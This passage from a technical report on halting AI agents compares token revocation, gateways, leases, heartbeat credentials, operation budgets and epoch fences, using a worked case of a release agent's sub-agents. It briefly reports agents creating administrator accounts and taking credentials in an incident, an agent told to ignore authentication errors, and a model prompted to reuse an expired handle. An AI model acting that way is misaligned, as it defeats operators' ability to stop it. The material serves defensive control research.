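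Redell considered several remedies. The system could search every program's memory for copies, but it would have to suspend everything else during the search. It could forbid copying, but programs pass capabilities to each other by copying them, so capabilities would be nearly useless. The owner could also give the object a new identity, but this would invalidate every existing capability for it at once, including those of people who should keep access. The modern equivalent of changing the object's identity is replacing the key that an issuer uses to sign tokens.

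Redell found it better never to hand over the real capability. The owner instead creates an intermediary program, which Redell calls a caretaker, and gives the recipient permission only to call it. The caretaker holds the real capability and uses it on the recipient's behalf. To withdraw access, the owner changes what the caretaker holds, which makes every copy of the permission useless at once. An owner who wants to cut off only some recipients can set up a separate caretaker for each.

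This method adds a program call to every access. Redell expected that call to take much longer than the access itself for something as quick as reading from memory. He therefore also described a lighter version, in which the intermediary is a small record that the operating system follows automatically. If one program passes access to a second and the second passes it to a third, the records form a chain, and each program can cut off the access it handed out. But the system then has to follow the whole chain on every use. It could save time by caching recently followed chains, but it would have to clear the cache whenever a record changed. Token lookups involve the same tradeoff between speed and up-to-date information.

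A company can apply Redell's idea to agents by putting a gateway between them and the services they use. The gateway holds the services' real tokens, and the agents get a credential that works only at the gateway. Switching off the release agent's access at the gateway then blocks its new calls to all of those services, including outside services that are slow to revoke tokens or can't revoke them. In normal operation, the gateway delays every call, and if it fails, all the agents behind it stop. Switching off access there also doesn't stop an agent that has obtained a real token or has another route to the service, and it doesn't cancel requests the gateway has already passed on.

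### Revocation in the worked case

Suppose the operator of the release agent revokes the sub-agents' tokens at 14:00:00 and the agents cannot get new ones. The table shows what can still happen, using the publishing times and message delay from the examples above. It leaves out the calls, at most ten, that a service had already checked by 14:00:00.

| How services check the tokens | Who must receive the revocation | Further calls by the sub-agents | Total further effects |
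|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every use | The issuer | 0 | 32 |
| Lookup, with answers cached for five minutes | The issuer | Up to 3,000 | Up to 3,032 |
| Signed token and a list, with up to ten minutes' delay | The issuer, then every service by download | Up to 6,000 | Up to 6,032 |
| Signed token and a pushed message, acted on after 168 seconds | Every service | 1,680 | 1,712 |
| Signed token, with no notice to services | Nobody does | 27,000 | 27,032 |
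| Gateway, switched off for the release agent | The gateway | 0 | 32 |

With a five-minute cache, each of the ten sub-agents can make up to 300 more calls, for a total of 3,000. This worst case occurs if every service refreshed its cached answer just before the halt. If the services refreshed at random times, the expected total would be about 1,500.

No row falls below 32, because the deployment service has already checked the agent's token and the other 31 effects rely on other credentials. The operator could revoke those too, but the queue worker probably sends messages for other programs, and revoking its credential would stop their messages too. Deleting the release agent's thirty messages from the queue would be more precise.

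Revocation is very precise when credentials are separate. If the shared sub-agent holds one token for the release agent's work and another for the other team's, the operator can revoke the first and leave the second alone. Revocation also avoids the steady flow of renewals that frequent expiry requires, so an agent with a long-lived token can work through the day without renewing it. If services look up the token on every use, revocation takes effect as soon as the issuer records it, and no other method of telling services about it is faster.

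### Revocation in practice

Commercial products often require several steps for what an operator might think of as one action. The "kill switch" for AI agents from Okta, which sells identity software to companies, is a set of manual instructions. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. An administrator who carried out only these three steps for the release agent would have prevented none of the 27,000 calls, because the sub-agents already had their tokens.

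Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger Okta's switch automatically either. The company advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow. The time staff take to read the alert and follow the procedure adds to any delay at the services. If that takes five minutes, the ten sub-agents make another 3,000 calls before revocation begins.

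An operator also has to decide how much to revoke. GitHub's announcement *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (August 2026) describes a change to the controls on its code-hosting platform. Previously, an emergency action applied to all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now choose one type, such as personal access tokens or the SSH keys programmers use to upload code, for a single user or a whole organisation. They can delete the credentials or only withdraw their authorisation to reach the organisation's resources through single sign-on. GitHub logs each action and e-mails the people affected.

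Revoking credentials by type lets an administrator delete an employee's access tokens and leave the SSH keys working. But a credential's type doesn't show which program uses it. If an agent and an unrelated script both use personal access tokens from the same account, revoking by type stops both. If the agent also has an SSH key, it can still use that key after its access tokens are revoked. Giving each agent its own account or credentials makes it much easier to choose what to revoke, but somebody has to set these up before the emergency.

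Revocation is often only part of stopping an agent. OpenAI reports that it responded to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident by removing administrator accounts its agents had created, blocking network and repository access, and stopping the evaluations the agents were running in. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials the agents had taken.

If someone steals an agent's credential, stopping the agent isn't enough, because the thief can still use the credential from another machine. Services will refuse the credential once it is revoked, no matter who presents it, but someone first has to know that it needs revoking. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a theft from Drift, a marketing product with an AI chat agent that connects to customers' accounts at services such as Salesforce. Attackers broke into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and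 June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections. In August they used these tokens to take data, and more than 700 organisations were exposed.

Many of the tokens were months old, but nobody had revoked them and they had not expired. The services accepted them, and the attackers' requests looked like ordinary automated traffic. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells products for this problem, so his wider claims about the industry deserve some caution, but the weakness he identifies is real. Even an issuer that could have cancelled every token in a second would have had no reason to do so until someone noticed the theft. A token that lasted an hour would have stopped working on its own, unless the thieves could renew it.

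## Permissions that expire unless renewed

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. It ends even if a problem goes unnoticed, as the theft of the Drift tokens did at first. An operator can also halt an agent by refusing to renew its leases.

Few studies of long-running agents cover permissions that expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those works had ways to grant and check permission, but almost no ways to revoke it during use or let it expire with age.

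### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for workstations that shared a file server. Each workstation kept copies of the files it used, which became outdated if somebody changed the originals. The server therefore sent each file with a lease of perhaps ten seconds. The workstation could use its copy without checking with the server until the lease expired. It then had to request an extension, and it received the new version if the file had changed. Before changing a file, the server requested approval from every workstation with a lease on it. If one didn't answer, the server waited for that lease to expire before making the change.

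When a workstation stopped responding, the server couldn't determine whether it had crashed, had lost its connection or was still reading the file. This didn't matter, because the workstation had no right to use its copy after the lease ended.

An issuer can grant an agent permission for a short term. The agent asks for a renewal before the term ends, and services refuse requests that arrive after an unrenewed term. To halt the agent, the operator tells the issuer to stop renewing. No message has to reach the agent or the services, which helps if the network has failed or nobody knows where all the sub-agents are running. If a renewal message is lost, the agent loses its permission instead of continuing to run as it would after a lost stop signal. The operator can calculate when the permission will have ended everywhere by adding the longest term the issuer has granted, plus an allowance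 for clock error, to the time renewals stopped.

Gray and Cheriton let leases lapse in this way for system files that nearly every workstation needed. The server regularly broadcast an extension of the leases on these files. To update a file, the server left that file's lease out of the broadcast and waited for it to expire. It didn't have to contact the workstations individually or keep a list of them.

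The disadvantage is that a permission keeps working until its term ends. A shorter term ends it sooner but requires more renewals. Gray and Cheriton estimated the effect of lease length using a mathematical model and a record of one workstation's file use. A ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if the workstation checked before every use. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired, so longer terms could reduce it only slightly more. On a slower network, where a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, ten-second leases made responses 10.1 percent slower than unlimited ones, and thirty-second leases made them 3.6 percent slower.

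These figures describe file use on 1980s machines, so a company can't use them to decide how long an agent's lease should be. But short leases worked well because a program could make many requests for each renewal, and that reason also applies to agents. An agent that makes one call a second under a ten-second lease needs one renewal for every ten calls, which adds only about 10% to the work if a renewal takes about as much work as a call.

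### Clock error

Leases depend on clocks, and no two machines' clocks agree exactly. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a fast server clock or a slow workstation clock was dangerous because the workstation could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server. The opposite errors only ended leases early and caused extra renewals.

To stay on the safe side, the workstation used each lease for less time than the server had granted:

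usable term = granted term − time to deliver and process the message − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the difference between the clocks. If the server grants ten seconds, the message takes 0.1 seconds, and the clocks may differ by 0.5 seconds, the workstation can use the lease for 9.4 seconds. If the message delay and the clock allowance together exceed the granted term, the workstation can't use the lease.

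A lease can state a duration instead of an end time, so the machines' clocks only need to run at nearly the same speed and don't have to agree on the time of day. *Bodega* (2025), a design for databases with copies in several places, uses leases of this kind. The holder stops using the lease slightly early and the grantor waits slightly longer before treating it as over, so a small difference in clock speed does no harm.

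Sometimes a machine has to determine the age of a time that another machine recorded. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) uses clocks that report a range certain to contain the true time. A machine treats a recorded time as more than ten seconds old only if the latest time in the recorded range, plus ten seconds, is before the earliest time in the current range. This rule suits someone who needs to know that a lease has definitely ended, such as an operator confirming a halt. A service deciding whether to accept an agent's request should instead refuse as soon as the lease may have ended.

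On the Amazon servers that Davis and colleagues used, the average clock error was below 50 microseconds, which is negligible for a lease of several seconds. Programming mistakes are probably a bigger risk. Davis and colleagues point to lease bugs in two implementations of Raft, a method for keeping copies of a database in agreement. Users reported the bugs in 2016 and 2024, and the reports were still open when the paper appeared.

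A lease can also end much earlier or later than intended if the clock that measures it jumps. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking method for the Redis database, notes that Redis measured expiry with a clock that an administrator or a time-correction program could suddenly move forwards or backwards. Programmers can avoid this problem by measuring durations with a clock that never goes backwards and ignores such corrections.

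### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (HBHC; Deochake, 2026) applies the idea of a lease to agents that create sub-agents. A heartbeat is a regular signed message showing that whoever granted a permission still approves of it. A sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat from its parent, the agent that created it. When the parent stops producing heartbeats, the credentials of all its sub-agents soon stop working.

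The design relies on digital signatures and hashes. A program makes a signature with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The protocol has four steps.

1. **Creating the keys.** The parent has one key pair for its identity and another for heartbeats. It derives a private key for each sub-agent from its own secret and the sub-agent's identifier, using a method from Bitcoin wallets. It then issues a credential containing the sub-agent's public key and a hash that ties the credential to the parent's heartbeat key. The sub-agent doesn't receive the parent's private keys.
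2. **Producing a heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into numbered intervals of length Δh, such as ten seconds. In each interval, the parent hashes the interval's number together with its public heartbeat key, signs the result and sends it to its sub-agents. The message is about 168 bytes long.
3. **Proving permission.** When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat's interval number and signature, and returns the result with its credential. Because the random number changes every time, an eavesdropper can't reuse the proof.
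4. **Checking the proof.** The service checks that the heartbeat is no older than a maximum age, Wmax, and that the parent signed it. It also checks that the credential belongs to that parent and that the sub-agent signed the random number. It refuses the request if any check fails.

The service needs only its own clock and the parent's public heartbeat key, which it has stored in advance, so it can detect that the parent has stopped even when it can't contact the parent or any central issuer.

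#### Why the limit is 40 seconds

Deochake recommends ten-second intervals and a maximum heartbeat age of three intervals, or 30 seconds. Suppose the parent sends its heartbeat at the start of interval 100 and an operator stops the parent immediately afterward. A service will accept that heartbeat for 40 seconds, through interval 100 and the next three intervals. If the operator stops the parent at the end of interval 100, the service will accept the heartbeat for about 30 more seconds.

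More generally, let *e* be the number of the last heartbeat's interval. The service accepts the heartbeat until the time *e*Δh + Wmax + Δh on its own clock. The parent can't have stopped before interval *e* began, at time *e*Δh, so the sub-agent has at most Wmax + Δh left after the stop. If the service's clock is slow by up to ε, it may accept the heartbeat for that much longer. The longest time for which a sub-agent can keep authenticating is therefore:

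Wmax + Δh + ε

With the recommended settings and perfect clocks, this is 30 + 10 + 0 = 40 seconds. A one-second clock error increases it to 41.

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings, and 7.8 seconds with settings that should allow at most eight. In one test with three levels of agents, a service first refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, which is over the eight-second limit. Deochake counts this test as passed, and the excess is small enough that it could come from the timing of the test program's attempts.

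#### Tests with many agents

In the largest test of a hierarchy, Deochake arranged 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. He stopped the root and recorded when each of the other 48 agents could no longer authenticate. The last agent lost access after 16 seconds, within the test's 20-second limit. Agents three levels below the root lost access about as quickly as those directly below it, so the delay didn't build up from level to level.

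Another test used five workers running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After Deochake stopped their orchestrator, workers with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired at the end of the hour. With HBHC, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. A chart in the paper shows 175 calls for OAuth and zero for HBHC, but the zero excludes calls made before the heartbeat became too old.

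Deochake also instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. An agent restrained only by guardrails, which are software filters on its inputs and outputs, made 20 successful calls after its permission should have ended. With HBHC, the agent kept trying but all ten attempts failed, so the protocol doesn't rely on the model to stop making calls.

HBHC increased the total time for five programming tasks by 0.71 percent, from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds. The cryptographic work takes well under a millisecond in the faster of Deochake's two implementations, while a call to the language model takes seconds. Sending heartbeats to 1,000 sub-agents every ten seconds uses about 16 kilobytes per second.

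The paper's main result is a 90-fold reduction in how long sub-agents can continue after a halt, from the 3,600-second lifetime of an OAuth token to 40 seconds. Against the 300-second certificates that the paper also includes, the reduction is 7.5-fold. Both comparisons assume that the older credentials are left to expire. Looking up tokens on every use stops sub-agents even sooner, but only while the service can reach the issuer, whereas HBHC's limit holds even when the service is cut off.

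### Limits of heartbeat credentials

A thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely. Stopping the parent then no longer stops the heartbeats, so someone has to tell every service to reject the key, which requires a working network. Deochake recommends keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can sign messages without revealing the key. The parent's identity key needs the same protection. In the published design, the heartbeat key and the sub-agents' keys all derive from it, so someone who stole it could calculate the others.

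An enclave also doesn't help if the parent's software keeps requesting signatures from it. Deochake assumes that the operator can shut down the parent. But if the parent is an agent running the heartbeat program and it misses its stop signal, it will keep renewing its sub-agents' permission. It would be safer to run the heartbeat program separately, where the operator can stop it without the agent's cooperation.

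Cutting off one sub-agent is harder than cutting off all of them. HBHC does it by no longer sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get it from a sibling or by listening to the network. An operator who distrusts a particular sub-agent also needs a way to revoke its credential.

An agent keeps its access for longer if the service's clock is behind. With the clock 30 seconds behind, Deochake measured 70 seconds of continued access instead of 40. A clock that is ahead shortens access and can make a service refuse agents that still have permission. Neither effect matters much if services keep their clocks within a second of the true time, which is usually possible on a connected network.

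The most serious practical drawback is that a network failure can stop agents nobody wanted to halt. If a failure splits the network and cuts the parent off from its sub-agents, the sub-agents all lose access within about 40 seconds. Deochake acknowledges that this is unacceptable for critical work. Occasional lost heartbeats cause less trouble, because a sub-agent can miss several in a row before its last one becomes too old. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15 percent of requests. Reducing the maximum heartbeat age from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11 percent. Real losses often come in bursts, so actual results could be worse.

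Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes reduces wrongful refusals without extending the limit. Deochake also suggests giving sub-agents heartbeats in advance, but this delays a halt. A sub-agent with heartbeats for the next three intervals could continue for up to 70 seconds after its parent stopped, even with perfect clocks.

### Limiting the number of operations

The harm an agent can do before its permission expires also depends on how fast it works. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 during a one-minute lease, while an agent making 100 requests a second can make 6,000. The number of unauthorised operations is at most the agent's speed multiplied by the permission's remaining lifetime.

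*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Its design, the Capability Coherence System, is based on how computer processors share memory. Each processor keeps its own copies of data it uses often, and these become outdated when another processor changes the data. Cache coherence rules prevent processors from using outdated copies. Parakhin treats a credential as a copy of a permission. When the issuer revokes the permission, each agent still has an outdated copy, so the system needs a rule for when that copy stops working.

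He matches the four states of a common coherence scheme to states of a credential:

| State of a copy in memory | Corresponding state of a credential |
|---|---|
| Modified: one processor can change the data | One agent can delegate the permission |
| Exclusive: one processor has the only copy | One agent is the only holder |
| Shared: several processors have copies | Several agents hold the permission |
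| Invalid: no processor may use the copy | The issuer has revoked the permission |

Parakhin also includes intermediate states for revocations that the issuer has sent but agents have not yet acknowledged. These states are useful because unauthorised operations happen during that interval. The comparison isn't exact, since credentials can expire and data in a processor's memory doesn't. Parakhin has also only sketched a proof of the correspondence.

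Suppose an agent receives permission for *n* operations and must return to the issuer for more. If it has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes the permission, it can perform only *n* − *k* more before it has to ask again, and the issuer then refuses. The agent can therefore perform at most *n* unauthorised operations no matter how fast it works, although a faster agent reaches the limit sooner.

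#### Results from the simulations

Parakhin compared this method with three others in a simulation that advances in steps called ticks. With eager revocation, the issuer notifies every agent immediately and waits for acknowledgements. With lazy revocation, agents check with the issuer at regular intervals. With the lease method, credentials expire. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations over ten runs of each scenario.

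| Method | Upper limit | Sales agent | Banking agents | Agents with a sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | Speed × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Lazy | Speed × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation limit | *n* for each permission | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent performed 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revoked its permission at the start. With a lease of 60 ticks, the agent performed 6,000 unauthorised operations, compared with 50 under a limit of 50 operations. The 120-fold reduction that Parakhin emphasises follows directly from the numbers he chose. A shorter lease or a larger operation limit would have reduced the difference.

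Parakhin also reports that the sales results match the formulas exactly. This confirms that the simulation follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that real services would behave the same way. All ten sales runs were identical because the scenario involved no chance. For the lazy method, however, his prediction of 2,400 uses a network delay of one tick, although the scenario's stated delay is five. With five ticks, the formula gives a limit of 2,800, so the result is within the limit but doesn't match it exactly.

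The operation limit did no better than the lease in the banking scenario. Ten agents worked slowly, and their leases had only 20 ticks left when the issuer revoked the permission, so their speed made little difference. The operation limit's results also varied much more between runs.

In the third scenario, five agents suddenly became more active and a monitoring system automatically revoked their permission. The lease allowed about 184 times as many unauthorised operations as the operation limit, but leases lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease could expire before the simulation ended. Lazy revocation did best because the agents happened to check with the issuer soon after the revocation, while notifications slowed eager revocation. The best method therefore depends on the agents' speed, the network and the timing of checks.

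#### Using an operation limit in practice

Something other than the agent should count the operations, because a faulty or compromised agent could ignore its own count. Each service can count the calls it receives, but an agent that uses the same permission at five services, each with a limit of 20 calls, can make 100 calls in total. To enforce one limit across all of them, the services need a shared counter or a gateway.

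A smaller limit also means more renewals. An agent with a limit of 50 operations has to contact the issuer for 2 percent of its operations, and one with a limit of 10 has to do so for 10 percent.

Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations per second shouldn't hold credentials limited only by time. That seems reasonable for long-lived tokens, but an operation limit alone sets no deadline. An agent that makes one call a day and has 20 calls left could still act almost three weeks after a halt. A permission can have both limits and end at whichever the agent reaches first. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a similar combination, where an agent's extra authority ends when its lease expires, the agent gives it up or its budget runs out.

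Neither limit accounts for how harmful each operation is. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations to do as much damage as possible. Deleting a customer database might take only one operation. A company might therefore allow many operations for reading documents but require a new permission for every deployment.

### Expiry in the worked case

Suppose the release agent's orchestrator produces heartbeats under HBHC's recommended settings, and the stop signal at 14:00:00 reaches only the orchestrator. The sub-agents keep running, but services refuse their calls from 14:00:40 at the latest. Ten sub-agents making one call a second can make at most 400 more calls, compared with 27,000 if their tokens lasted until 14:45.

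If each sub-agent instead has a budget of 20 calls that only the issuer can renew, all ten together can make at most 200 calls after the halt. They will usually make fewer, because most will already have used part of their budget. The table shows the effect of the limits at other speeds.

| Limit on each sub-agent | One call every ten seconds | One call a second | Ten calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
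| Token valid for 45 minutes | 2,700 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 40 seconds | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20 calls | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 seconds or 20 calls, whichever comes first | 40 | 200 | 200 |

The shared sub-agent can keep working for the other team if it has a separate credential tied to that team's heartbeats.

As with revocation, the other 32 effects still happen. At one call a second, the total is therefore 432 with the time limit or 232 with the budget. Expiry would stop the messages and the job only if the programs responsible for them also required a current heartbeat from the release agent's orchestrator.

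### A paused program can act after its lease ends

These limits work only if the sink checks the permission. If the agent's software checks its own lease and the sink accepts the result, an action can take effect long after the lease has ended.

Kleppmann gives the example of a program that obtains a lease on a file before changing it. The program then pauses, perhaps because its programming language has stopped it to free up memory. During the pause the lease expires, and a second program obtains a new lease and changes the file. The first program then resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and overwrites the second program's work. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

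Checking the lease again just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. The request can also be delayed after the program sends it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds, longer than many leases last.

In the worked case, a sub-agent might check its permission at 14:00:39, find it valid and then pause until 14:02:00 before sending its request. The sink will refuse the request if it checks the heartbeat on arrival, but if it relies on the sub-agent's earlier check, it will accept the request 80 seconds after the permission ended. The same problem can occur inside a service that checks a request on arrival and then leaves it waiting before the commit point.

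The developers of etcd, a data store that many programs use to manage leases, provide two small programs that reproduce the problem. One acts as a client whose lease has expired, and the other as the storage that the client tries to change. The client's late request succeeds unless the storage checks a version number that increases with each new lease. Kleppmann recommends this check.

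## Versioned epochs: refusing work issued before the halt

Version numbers make it possible to detect outdated permissions without measuring time. The issuer puts its current number on every permission it grants. To end those permissions, it raises the number, and sinks then refuse requests that carry a lower one. A program that resumes after a minute's pause still has its old number, as does a message that has waited in a queue for an hour.

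### Numbered locks

The method comes from software that lets programs take turns changing shared data. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that gives programs locks on files. Several installations each handled tens of thousands of programs at once. Chubby's locks are advisory, meaning a program can change a file without holding its lock. A program that has lost its lock without detecting the loss can therefore still do damage.

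To prevent this, the holder of a lock can request a sequencer from Chubby, a short piece of data that contains the lock's name, whether the holder has it alone or shares it, and a generation number. The holder sends the sequencer with its requests to other services, which can refuse a request if the sequencer is out of date.

In 2016, Kleppmann called such a number a "fencing token" and applied it to his example of the paused program. The first program's lease carries token 33 and the second's carries 34. The storage records 34 when the second program writes to the file. When the first program resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage refuses it. Hazelcast, a company whose software shares data between machines, has built a lock based on this idea.

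The storage doesn't need to know how long the first program paused or whether its clock was right. It only compares two numbers.

The example works because the second program's write brings the higher token to the storage. If the first program's late write had arrived before the second program's, the storage would have accepted it. When an operator halts an agent, there may be no second program, so somebody has to notify the sinks directly.

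### Raising the epoch and installing fences

An epoch does for an agent's permissions what the token does for a lock. If the current epoch is *e*, a halt retires it and raises the number to *e* + 1. A fence is a rule at a sink that refuses every request carrying a retired epoch. In outline, the method works like this:

```
Issuer
  grant(actions):
      if halted: refuse
      return signed permission (actions, epoch = current)

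  halt():
      save to disk: halted = true, current = current + 1
      tell every sink: fence = current
      report success once every sink has confirmed

Sink
  on receiving a new fence:
      save it to disk, then confirm

  on receiving a request:
      if the signature is invalid or request.epoch < fence: refuse
      otherwise continue with the other checks
```

Suppose the agent's permissions carry epoch 7. The halt raises the number to 8, and each sink with a fence refuses anything below 8. The signature prevents the agent from changing the 7 to an 8, and the issuer's "halted" setting prevents the issuer from giving the agent a new permission with epoch 8.

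In Zhu and Wang's proposed method, raising the epoch takes effect immediately at the issuer, so nobody can use epoch 7 to obtain, delegate or extend a permission. But permissions granted earlier still work at any sink without a fence, because that sink has no information about the new epoch number. When Zhu and Wang raised the epoch without installing a fence, a sink still accepted work that the agent had already scheduled.

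Each sink installs its fence after verifying the halt notice, so some fences take effect before others. If a sink accepts old work in the meantime, it must produce a signed receipt that gives the positions of the request and the fence in its own log, showing that the request came first. The log order removes the need to compare the issuer's clock with the sink's, which would be unreliable for events a few milliseconds apart. If a sink never confirms its fence, the method reports the halt's completion as unknown instead of counting the timeout as success.

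### Cut-offs by time of issue

Many existing credentials carry their issue time instead of an epoch. An administrator can use that time as a rough version number and refuse any credential issued before the halt.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, offers such a cut-off for roles. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time, using temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions each time someone uses them. *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a ready-made rule, AWSRevokeOlderSessions, that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before the administrator applied the rule. Administrators can also write a similar rule with a cut-off time they choose. Keycloak, an open-source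 identity server, has a comparable setting called a not-before policy.

Like a fence, the AWS rule rejects credentials issued before the cut-off, but it doesn't stop the issuer from giving out new ones. A halted agent can therefore take on the role again and continue, unless the administrator also withdraws its permission to do so. The rule affects all users of the role, so any other program that shares it with the agent has to obtain new credentials.

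The rule also doesn't affect an agent that uses a person's long-term key, because only requests signed with temporary credentials have a time of issue.

These cut-offs are less reliable than epochs because clocks can be wrong. Suppose the issuer's clock is two seconds fast. A credential created at 13:59:59 carries the time 14:00:01 and passes a cut-off of 14:00:00. If the clock is slow, a credential created for another program just after the halt looks old, so services refuse it. An administrator can set the cut-off a few seconds late to catch more old credentials, but services will then also refuse more new ones.

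A more serious problem arises if an agent can exchange an old credential for a new one. The new credential carries a later time, even though it depends on a permission from before the halt. With epochs, the issuer can copy the old epoch number into the new credential, so the fence will refuse both.

### Changes that fall short of a halt

An agent's permissions can also change while it keeps working. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) handles this with an authority epoch, a version number for everything an agent may currently do. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence about the agent's reliability leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. When a worker tries to submit the order, the system refuses it because its epoch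 number is no longer current. The agent may be able to get approval again under the new limit.

The authority epoch increases even when an agent's permissions become broader. An order approved under a $1,000 limit needs new approval after the limit rises to $10,000, although the higher limit would also allow it. This causes some unnecessary refusals, but the sink doesn't have to work out whether the new permissions include the old ones.

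Sometimes only one action loses its approval. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance check has cleared an order for $8,000. If somebody withdraws that clearance while the order is waiting, the agent's general permissions and authority epoch stay the same, so a sink that checked only the epoch would accept the order. Shajari therefore adds an optional basis version, a separate number that goes up when the conditions behind existing approvals change in a way that requires another check. The sink refuses the order if either number is out of date.

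With both an epoch and a basis version, the company in the worked case could hold back a deployment without halting the release agent. If a security test failed after somebody had approved the deployment, the basis version would go up and the deployment would need new approval. The epoch would stay the same, so the agent's general permissions would remain in force.

Shajari tested the authority epoch in a trading program with a simulated broker. The system approved an action under epoch 1, and the epoch then rose to 2. When the action reached a local gateway, the gateway refused it without contacting the broker. Changing a dashboard's theme, which is unrelated to the agent's permissions, did not raise the epoch, and an earlier approval stayed valid.

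In another test, the agent lost its permission to trade live when market conditions became unfamiliar, and regained it when they returned to normal. The restored permission carried epoch 3. If the system had gone back to epoch 1, any orders left over from before the disruption would have become valid again.

These were controlled tests of one prototype, which doesn't include the basis version. They also don't show what would happen if the epoch changed after the gateway's check but before a real broker accepted the order. Comparing two epochs took about 0.08 microseconds in a separate benchmark, but getting the current epoch to every sink is likely to take far longer.

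### Permissions that end with one step of a task

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes of a long task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the agent has finished with them. PORTICO follows a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, what it must never use, and which events end each grant.

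To use something new, the agent goes through a cycle of request, grant and invoke:

1. The model requests a particular kind of access to a particular resource, such as writing to a certain file.
2. PORTICO checks the request against the contract. If a rule allows it, PORTICO grants a handle, which is a reference that works only for this task, epoch, resource and kind of access. Nothing has happened to the file yet.
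3. The model invokes a tool with the handle. PORTICO checks that the handle is still valid before it runs the tool.

When the grant ends, PORTICO removes the handle from the options it gives the model and refuses any later attempt to use it. The model may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The work begins in `src/api.py` and extends to `src/serialization.py`.

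| What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Gives access to the API file, its tests and the command that runs them |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract doesn't allow it |
| The agent requests the serialization file | Grants handles for reading and writing it |
| The agent reads and edits the file | Permits both actions |
| The tests pass | Ends the grant |
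| The agent uses an old handle again | Refuses, because the handle is out of date |

Only trusted events can end a grant. PORTICO runs the tests itself and relies on their result, but it ignores a statement by the model that the work is done. Reopening a grant takes a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of the task, so the model can't do it just by asking again. Like the issuer's part in a halt, this rule is meant to keep the agent from replacing a permission it has just lost.

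Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent completed its task in all ten runs with each version. When it then tried to read a file again after the grant should have ended, PORTICO refused in every run, while the other version allowed it in every run. This difference was nearly inevitable because the versions differed only in whether grants ended. The test confirms that PORTICO can refuse late reuse without disturbing the earlier work, but it doesn't show how often agents try to reuse old permissions.

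Further tests covered actions that change something, namely writing files, altering version-control data and sending network requests. In six cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle properly once and then, after the grant had ended, received a malicious instruction to use it again. PORTICO prevented all six late actions, while the version without withdrawal carried them all out.

Ending permissions early also prevented some legitimate work. Across 42 combinations of contracts and models on real software projects, agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts ended a grant too soon or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and some models didn't ask for a new one.

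In all these tests, PORTICO handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that when calls run concurrently, one can pass the check just before a grant ends and take effect just after. The system has to put the call and the end of the grant in a definite order, or check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect. Otherwise, ending the grant stops only the calls that PORTICO hasn't yet approved. This would matter for the release agent, whose ten sub-agents work in parallel.

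### How epochs fail

A fence has no effect until it reaches the sink. If a sink keeps its own copy of the current epoch, that copy can also become outdated, as with cached token lookups. Shajari proposes a maximum age for such copies. If a sink can't confirm the current epoch within that limit, it refuses the action or sends it for a complete new authorisation. With a five-second limit, ten sub-agents each making one call a second could complete about 50 calls after a halt, even if no notice arrived.

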